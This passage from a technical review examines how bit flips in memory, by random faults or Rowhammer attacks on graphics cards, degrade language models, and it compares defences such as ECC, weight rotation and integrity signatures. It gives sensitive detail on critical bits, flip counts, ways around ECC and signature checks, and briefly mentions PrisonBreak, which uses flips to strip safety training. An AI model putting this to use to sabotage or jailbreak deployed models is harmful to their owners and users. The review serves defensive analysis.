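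Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly 100% of its accuracy under the same kind of fault when its weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits each. Changing the number format therefore had a clearer effect than making the model 21 times as large.

These experiments cannot show how much harm the worst flip does. A hundred thousand random faults are very unlikely to hit a bit that is one in a billion, and even if one did, averaging over all the runs would hide the collapse. The four tests are also comparatively insensitive to faults. In the wider study, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 1.65% on average, while scores on text-generation tasks fell by 3.2%.

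*Not All Errors Are Equal* gives a rougher comparison of three models from different companies, with one random bit flip per run in FP16. The table shows the loss in percentage points when the flip hit a weight while the model was processing its prompt.

| Model | Weights | ARC (school science) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | HumanEval (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
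| DeepSeek 7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 8.5 billion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The smallest model lost the most on BoolQ, the largest lost the most on HumanEval, and the three were almost equal on ARC. The models also differ in design and training data, so these results are not good evidence about the effect of size.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* did find an advantage for larger models. It compared two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, and within each family, faults were more likely to leave the larger model's result unchanged. But these faults were in the instructions that a graphics card executes, not in stored weights. Many of them crashed the program, and over 90% of the crashes came from attempts to access invalid memory addresses, which has little to do with redundant weights. The advantage also did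 not hold across families, since the smaller GPT-2 was slightly more resilient than Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 14 times its size.

### The case for larger models

Yan and colleagues argue most directly that size protects a model. They flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits in the GGUF files of models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8% for the smallest model and 58.4% for the largest. They attribute the difference to larger models' redundancy and to the way those models spread information over many weights.

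But every model received the same number of flips, so the damage was far denser in the smaller models. Dividing each model's number of weights by the number of flips shows how large this difference was.

| Model size | Flips | Weights per flip | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 300,000 | 4.8% |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 1.4 million | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 500 | 14 million | 40.7% |
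| 70 billion | 5,000 | 14 million | 58.4% |

At 5,000 flips each, the accuracy of the model with 70 billion weights is 43 percentage points higher than that of the model with 7 billion. When both models have one flip per 14 million weights, the lead shrinks to 18 points. Some of that lead probably existed before the attack, because larger models usually score higher on the same questions. A fair measure would compare what share of its original accuracy each model lost.

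The experiment also did not isolate size in other ways. Yan and colleagues describe their models only as Qwen and DeepSeek models. The sizes match DeepSeek's R1 distilled series, in which the model with 1.5 billion weights is based on Qwen and the one with 70 billion on Llama. If these were the models, the smallest and largest in the comparison come from different families. GGUF files can also store weights in many number formats, and the paper does not specify which one each size used. The control group, 15 randomly chosen bits, tests whether the scanner picks more damaging bits than chance would, but it does not control for anything that varies with size.

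It's also unclear how they chose the 5,000 bits. Their scanner's final output is only 15 bits per model, so most of the flips must have come from somewhere else. These were probably not random flips in integer weights, because Liu and Chen made about 859,000 of those in Qwen2.5-0.5B in each run, and its perplexity nearly always stayed below 100. The flips may have hit the scales in the GGUF files, where one error changes a whole block of weights, or the bits may have been selected in some way.

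Yan and colleagues' result may still be compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that size made no difference. In a BF16 model, one flip of a top exponent bit does nearly all the damage, and extra weights don't dilute it. In a compressed model, most flips cause small errors that add up, and a larger model can spread 5,000 of them across more weights. Redundancy may well help in that case, but it would not hinder an attacker looking for one critical bit. Yan and colleagues did not compare the effect of a single chosen flip across model sizes.

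### What else changes with size

A clean test would vary only the number of weights and keep the number format, architecture, training and search effort the same. None of these studies does all of this.

Architecture can matter more than size. SBFA could break the INT8 version of Qwen3-14B by changing one weight but found no such weight in Gemma3-12B, which is only slightly smaller. Training may also matter. Across all the tasks and fault types that Sun and colleagues tested, Falcon3-7B lost an average of 1% of its performance and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.08%, although the two have similar designs and sizes. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because Falcon's weights and activations are spread more widely, so a flip moves a value less far from the normal range. They compared the distributions in only one layer and did not test this explanation.

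Size is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, since each token uses only some of the weights. Sun and colleagues compared a Llama-based model that has 18.4 billion weights and eight experts per layer with the corresponding ordinary Llama model, which has 3 billion weights. The larger model was slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice tests but more resilient on translation and on answering questions about a text.

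They explain that the router sends each token to two of the eight experts, so about a quarter of the prompt's tokens pass through a damaged expert. The error then spreads to the other tokens and can change the routing in later layers. A multiple-choice answer depends entirely on the first pass over the prompt. When the model writes a longer answer, many of the later tokens don't pass through the damaged expert.

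The router, which selects the experts a model uses, is also a target. In the translation test, memory faults in a router changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those runs at least one word or word fragment in the output also changed. Translation quality fell by only about 2% on average, but the faults were random, not chosen to do the most damage.

Search effort is the hardest factor to hold constant. Testing the same number of bit flips in every model covers a smaller share of the larger ones, but testing the same share soon takes too long as models grow. At the speed Guo and colleagues reported, testing one flip in every million bits of Qwen3-14B would take about three weeks on one graphics card. Randomly sampling the same share of each model would allow fairer comparisons between sizes but would still miss very rare critical bits.

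### The largest models tested

The table lists the largest clearly identified model for each kind of test. "Dense" means that every token uses all the weights in the feed-forward blocks.

| Kind of model | Test | Largest model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | one chosen flip (SBFA) | Qwen3-14B | MMLU accuracy 77% → 0% |
| Dense | 50 chosen flips (SilentStriker) | QwQ-32B | GSM8K accuracy 94.7% → 9.1% |
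| Dense | two random flips in one weight | Qwen2.5-32B | no clear difference from smaller models |
| Dense | 5,000 flips | a model with 70 billion weights | accuracy still 58.4% |
| Mixture of experts | two chosen sign flips (DNL) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 accuracy 78% → 0% |
| Mixture of experts | two random flips in one weight | Llama-based model with 18.4 billion weights | worse than a smaller dense model on some tasks, better on others |

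One mixture-of-experts model may have been much larger. Khalil and Hoque attacked an unidentified version of DeepSeek-V2, and it could be the version with 236 billion weights.

The evidence on single chosen flips in dense models therefore ends at about 15 billion weights. Within that range, there is no sign that size protects a model, but that may not hold for models dozens of times larger. Outside researchers could test models with hundreds of billions of weights, because developers have published some, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. SBFA's running time grows slowly with size, although a model that large would need many graphics cards to hold it.

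Outsiders can't calculate the chance that a random flip would harm a leading commercial model, because companies rarely disclose how many weights a model has or which number format they use to serve it. Without the weights, outsiders also can't look for activation outliers or count critical bits, though the companies could run these tests on their own copies. An outside attacker would need the weights to run any of the searches described here, but this protection comes from secrecy and would apply equally to a small model. Wang and colleagues found that harmful bit positions in a public language model often remained harmful after further training, so secrecy gives less protection to a commercial model built on a public one.

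## Real memory and protection of deployed models

Most of the flip counts reported so far come from flipping bits in software. Das and colleagues, Liu and Chen, and Wang and colleagues each loaded a model and used a program to overwrite the chosen bits. The searches behind SBFA, GDF-BFA, FlipLLM and SilentStriker flip many candidate bits and then restore them, which is practical only in software.

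Yan and colleagues claim to have ruined a language model's performance by disturbing physical memory, but their figures don't match what other teams have measured. The best-documented bit flips in graphics memory come from a University of Toronto group, which attacked image classifiers and the tables a computer uses to find its data.

### What a physical flip requires

A program can overwrite any bit of its own data, but an attacker using Rowhammer can flip a bit only if it is stored in a weak memory cell.

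The charge in memory cells leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row at a fixed interval, typically 32 to 64 milliseconds in a computer's main memory. Rowhammer flips a weak cell only if the attacker opens a nearby row often enough between two refreshes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) lists the lowest number of openings that flipped a bit in earlier laboratory tests: 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the newer DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type.

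The cell must also flip in the useful direction. The top exponent bit of a typical weight is 0, so a cell that only flips from 1 to 0 is useless there. The attacker then has to get that bit of the victim's weight stored in that exact cell and run a program that uses the same bank (a block of memory rows).

The difficulty of attacking a model in real memory depends on its number format. Most flips in an INT8 model are harmless, so the attacker needs one of the few critical bits to be stored in a weak cell, meaning a memory cell that can be flipped. In a 16-bit floating-point model, flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight may be enough, so the attacker only needs a weak cell at the right position within a two-byte weight.

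### Graphics memory, from eight flips to 100,000 per gigabyte

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. It targeted Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues tested four banks and found eight weak cells, of which six flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The weakest needed about 12,300 openings of a nearby row within one refresh interval to flip.

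They tried four of the 0-to-1 cells on five ImageNet classifiers with FP16 weights. Two cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and a single flip there cut average accuracy from 71.3% to below 0.1%. The other two lined up with mantissa bits, and flips there lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results of 50 attempts, each of which placed a different model weight in the cell, but eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the accuracy on average.

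The team did not attack a language model, but the same two cells would hit the top exponent bit in a BF16 language model, because BF16 has that bit in the same position as FP16. An INT8 model would have been harder to attack because only one of the eight cells lined up with a sign bit. That cell flips from 1 to 0, so it could only change negative weights.

Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, followed in 2026. They flip bits in page tables, which record where each program's data is stored. A changed entry can give the attacker's program access to memory that belongs to someone else. An attacker who can write to that memory can overwrite any weight in it, whether or not the weight is stored in a weak cell.

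Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that the GPUBreach team used such access to alter one branch in a mathematical library's code, which cut accuracy from 80% to 0% without changing any weights. The team also stole a language model's confidential weights, which did not damage the model.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then caused far more flips. GPUHammer had opened each attacked row about 16,000 times per refresh interval, barely enough to flip the weakest cell. GPUThor hammers up to 6.6 times as intensively, so many stronger cells flip too. The table compares the attacks on the A6000 with error correction switched off.

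| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attackers altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 | weights of image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | page tables |
| GPUBreach | 45 | page tables, then library code |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | page tables |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | page tables |

GPUThor produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000. A leading attack on DDR4 main memory reaches up to 550,000. Having more weak cells helps attacks that need a particular bit. An attacker with only eight would be unlikely to match one to a critical bit of an INT8 model, but would have far more chances with 100,000 per gigabyte.

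Most of the evidence is about GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that one of the 2026 teams found weaknesses in most of the 25 GDDR6 cards it tested, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. In tests, GPUThor caused no flips on GDDR6X cards, newer-generation GDDR6 cards, or cards with HBM, the memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. This is reassuring for owners of large deployed models, but HBM isn't immune in principle, since laboratory tests of an earlier version, HBM2, found flips at around 20,000 row openings.

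None of these graphics-card results shows a language model collapsing because of a flipped weight. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 25 flips to make language models ignore their safety training, and the GPUThor paper lists it among Rowhammer attacks on machine-learning models. But the same list includes the study of image classifiers by Hong and colleagues, which the GPUHammer paper describes as a simulation, so being listed doesn't prove that an attack flipped bits in real memory. *PrisonBreak* also doesn't aim to collapse the model, which must still work to comply with harmful requests.

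All of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's card, which someone who can only send text to a chatbot cannot do. GPUHammer's developers point out that two Nvidia features keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank. One divides a card's memory between customers, and the other reserves whole cards for a single customer.

### What error-correcting memory stops

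Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits with the data. On the A6000, one check byte appears to cover 16 bytes of data, which hold 16 INT8 weights or eight BF16 weights. The hardware can correct any single wrong bit in such a group and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different bit, in which case the hardware flips that bit and adds a fourth error.

TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia's first advice, in July 2025, was to switch on ECC. ECC takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs on that card by 3% to 10% in GPUHammer's tests.

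ECC stops an attack that flips one critical bit. It also stops the three-flip attack by Das and colleagues if the three bits are in different 16-byte groups, because the hardware corrects each one separately. An attacker needs at least three flips in the same group to change a weight unnoticed.

GPUThor sometimes achieves this. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000 with ECC on and recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, along with one silent corruption. Each of these detected errors stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The team estimates that about one such error per hour would keep a server down for around 5.5 hours a day. With ECC on, the attack would therefore mostly cause outages in a deployed model rather than wrong answers.

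Even a silent corruption may not ruin the model. If its four wrong bits fell at random among the 128 bits of eight BF16 weights, they would have about a 23% chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit.

Page tables remain a problem because programs can go on using corrupted data for about ten milliseconds after an error is detected, and the team used this delay to gain administrator rights on the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this worked with ECC on for all four cards, but the team tested it with ECC on only on the A6000, because the other three were rented and the cloud provider did not let customers switch ECC on.

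Nvidia published new advice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing capacity for research, Nvidia advises owners to combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, a hardware feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach. It also advises them to monitor memory errors and review who shares their cards. The isolation blocks the route to administrator rights through detected errors. It did not block the route through silent corruption, but the team found only one such corruption.

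Monitoring the error counts adds little overhead and can reveal an attack in progress. But Lin and colleagues caution that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### The claim of a remote flip in 31.7 seconds

Yan and colleagues report flipping a single bit in another computer's main memory in as little as 31.7 seconds, at 464.3 attacks per second, and reducing the accuracy of a compressed DeepSeek language model with 1.5 billion weights from 73.5% to zero. The attack is remote in the sense that the attacker logs in to an account on the victim's machine over the network and runs a program there. According to the paper, the attacker needs no administrator rights, but one of its methods for locating the bit loads a module into the operating system's kernel, which normally requires them.

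The two numbers in the claim come from different rounds of the experiment. The round with 464.3 attacks per second took 32.9 seconds, and the round that took 31.7 seconds had 345.5 attacks per second.

It is also unclear what the rate counts. The text defines it as memory accesses per second, but it seems to be the "number of flips" in the results table divided by the length of the test. For the round at 464.3, the table lists 35,460 under "number of flips". Dividing this by the rate gives 76 seconds, and the other five rounds give 72 to 82 seconds, all within the 60 to 120 seconds allowed for each test.

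If these really are flips, the attack caused tens of thousands of them while targeting one bit. They could not all be flips of that bit, because a disturbed cell stays flipped until something rewrites it.

If the figure of 464.3 per second counts memory accesses, the rate is far too low to flip bits. It gives about 30 accesses in each 64-millisecond refresh interval, and even the most sensitive memory in the GPUHammer list needs 4,800. Continuing for half a minute doesn't help, because every refresh restores the charge and the count starts again.

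The printed attack code doesn't resolve this. It makes 200 million accesses, which would take five days at the reported rate. If one "attack" means one pass through the innermost loop, which makes ten accesses, the rate rises to about 300 accesses per refresh interval, still too low by a factor of 16.

The paper doesn't name the type of memory, so readers can't compare the reported access rate with the threshold for that type. The program may have accessed memory much faster than the paper reports, but the published figures aren't enough to show that Rowhammer caused the model to fail. The abstract also describes a model that calls for the extermination of humanity in response to ordinary queries, but in the printed example the model was prompted to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated.

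### Rotating away the outliers

Some defences change the model so that a flip does less damage. Liu and Chen's Rotated Robustness spreads each activation outlier over many coordinates and adjusts the weights to keep the output the same.

Two coordinates are enough to show why. Suppose the inputs are *a* and *b* and their weights are *u* and *v*, so the output is *au* + *bv*. Replace the inputs with

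(*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2,

and the weights with

(*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2.

The new output is

½(*a* + *b*)(*u* + *v*) + ½(*a* − *b*)(*u* − *v*) = *au* + *bv*,

because the terms *av* and *bu* cancel. (Strictly speaking, this operation is a reflection, but it has the same effect here as a rotation.)

| | First input | Second input | First weight | Second weight | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
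| Before | 100 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 4 |
| After | 72.1 | 69.3 | 0.375 | −0.332 | 4 |

Before the rotation, an error of 1 in the first weight changes the output by 100. Afterwards, the same error in either weight changes it by about 70. Repeating the step with larger and larger groups of coordinates reduces the outlier further. An input of 500 spread over 4,096 coordinates contributes only 500/64, or about 7.8, to each.

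The method runs the model on sample text to find the coordinates with the largest activations, then mixes those most thoroughly. The owner rotates the weights once, in advance, but the model has to rotate its activations every time it runs. The rotation itself doesn't change the model's output, but the owner must convert the rotated weights to INT8 again, and this rounding means the output is no longer exactly the same.

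Liu and Chen repeated their random-flip test on four models with the defence. None failed, not even Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without the defence. The highest perplexity in any run was 15.5. By the same estimate as before, each model could still have up to about ten critical bits despite zero failures in 1,000 runs.

They also ran Progressive Bit Search separately on each defended model. OPT-125M lasted until the 79th flip, Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted until the 99th, and the other six models withstood all 100. No undefended model had lasted beyond the 18th flip. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.5% on four MMLU subjects, close to its score before the attack.

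This is a large improvement, but stronger searches exist. This one needed at least two flips on every undefended model, even though Liu and Chen had already found single fatal bits in three of them. A model that survives 100 flips chosen by this search could still have a critical bit that the search missed. The defence was not tested against SBFA.

Much of the benefit comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing method that rotates models to make them easier to compress, also kept the five largest models below the threshold for all 100 flips. The new method lasted longer only on the three smallest.

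Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. They took the three single flips that had ruined undefended models and calculated how many stored bits the attacker would have to change to cause the same error in the rotated weights. The counts were 1,906, 6,133 and 12,197. An attacker could look for a new error instead of reproducing an old one, and Liu and Chen do not present these counts as a minimum for all attacks.

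The defence also covers only the INT8 weight matrices. It does not protect the normalisation weights, the scales or the table that turns tokens into vectors, and Guo and colleagues found critical bits among the values that stay in 16-bit format. An attacker might also target the data that describes the rotation, which Liu and Chen assumed the attacker could not change. They did not test floating-point weights either, and dividing an outlier by 64 would help little if a weight reached 10^38.

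### Spreading the work of important weights

Forget and Rewire, a defence by Nazari and colleagues that spreads an important weight's function across copies, had worked well on small image transformers. Liu and Chen adapted it to language models and found it less effective than rotation against chosen flips. It prevented all failures in the random-flip test, but under Progressive Bit Search every model failed within 46 flips, and only six of the eight withstood more flips than they had without it. An attacker who knows which connections the defence has rewired can flip a bit in each copy, which took one to six flips for the three known failures.

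The defence also made processing a prompt take 2.5 to 8.6 times as long, partly because software doesn't yet run the special operations it needs efficiently on graphics cards. Liu and Chen, whose own method competes with this one, chose its settings. They rewired only a small share of the connections to limit the overhead, and a larger share might have given more protection.

### Checking for changed weights

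An integrity check looks for damaged weights without changing the model. The owner computes a short signature for each group of weights while the model is known to be sound, and the system recomputes the signatures later. If a group's signature has changed, the system can reload that group from a clean copy.

Liu and Chen tested RADAR, which stores a two-bit signature for every 512 weights and so adds only 0.05% to storage. They recomputed the signatures every time the model ran. This added 2% to 5% to the time for processing a prompt, because one check covered thousands of tokens. When writing an answer, the model runs once for every new token, so the check added 32% to 131% to the time per token on the three larger models.

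Checking less often takes less computing time but leaves a damaged model running for longer. On Mistral-Nemo, a model with about 12 billion weights, each check took about 72 milliseconds. Running it once a minute would take only about 0.12% of the time, but users could receive nonsense for up to a minute after a flip. This schedule may suit an owner who can accept a short failure but not a lasting one.

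RADAR sets damaged groups to zero instead of reloading them, which explains its worst result. In the random-flip test, each group of 512 weights received an average of 1.2 flips, so about 70% of the groups contained at least one. Zeroing so many groups destroyed the model in every run. Real memory would rarely have so many errors at once, and reloading the groups from a clean copy would have solved the problem. But zeroing even a few weights is risky, as Das and colleagues found when they tried to repair their damaged model.

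Under Progressive Bit Search, all eight models with RADAR failed within 100 flips. An attacker who knows the signature scheme and its secret keys needs only two flips to reproduce a known failure: one to cause it and another in the same group to restore the signature. A longer cryptographic signature would make this impractical but would take more computation.

The table summarises Liu and Chen's comparison. The times cover four models, and the flip counts cover eight. The last column gives the number of bit changes that reproduce one of the three known single-flip failures when the attacker knows the defence.

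| Defence | Extra time, reading a prompt | Extra time, writing a token | Flips until perplexity passes 100 | Changes to reproduce a known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 2–18 | 1 |
| Forget and Rewire | 149–759% | 51–221% | 46 at most | 1–6 |
| RADAR | 2–5% | −1 to 131% | 100 at most | 2 |
| QuaRot | 14–68% | 4–15% | 40 to over 100 | 2,714–12,341 |
| Rotated Robustness | 5–14% | 0.5–10% | 79 to over 100 | 1,906–12,197 |

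Checks and rotation address different problems, and an owner could use both. Neither would have stopped the GPUBreach team, which changed the library code rather than the weights. An attacker with full access to memory could also alter the signatures, so the owner needs to store them where the attacker cannot write.

### Checking for impossible values

A range check is simpler than a signature. It raises an alarm if a weight is larger than any weight in that layer should be. This would catch the exponent flips that GPUHammer used to ruin image classifiers. Such flips are the crudest attack on floating-point models and the easiest to carry out in real memory.

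A range check would miss more careful attacks. SBFA's range rule makes it, in effect, a test against an attacker who knows about the check, and it still broke every BF16 model tested with one flip. A range check would catch little in INT8, since sign flips like the three that Liu and Chen traced produce other ordinary integers. None of these studies measured the overhead of a range check, but like a signature check, it has to read every weight.

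### Guarding only the worst matrix

Protecting only the matrix with the most critical bits would add less overhead, but it fails because the attacker can use another matrix. Guo and colleagues showed this by excluding the worst matrix of LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct from their search. The most vulnerable location also differs between models, and the three fatal bits Liu and Chen traced were in three different kinds of matrix.

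To protect only the matrices that contain critical bits, an owner would have to find all of them, and the available searches could miss some because they test only the candidates they rank highest. There is little reason to take that risk with integrity checks, because signatures for all the weight matrices need only 0.05% more storage, and checking them once a minute takes almost no time.
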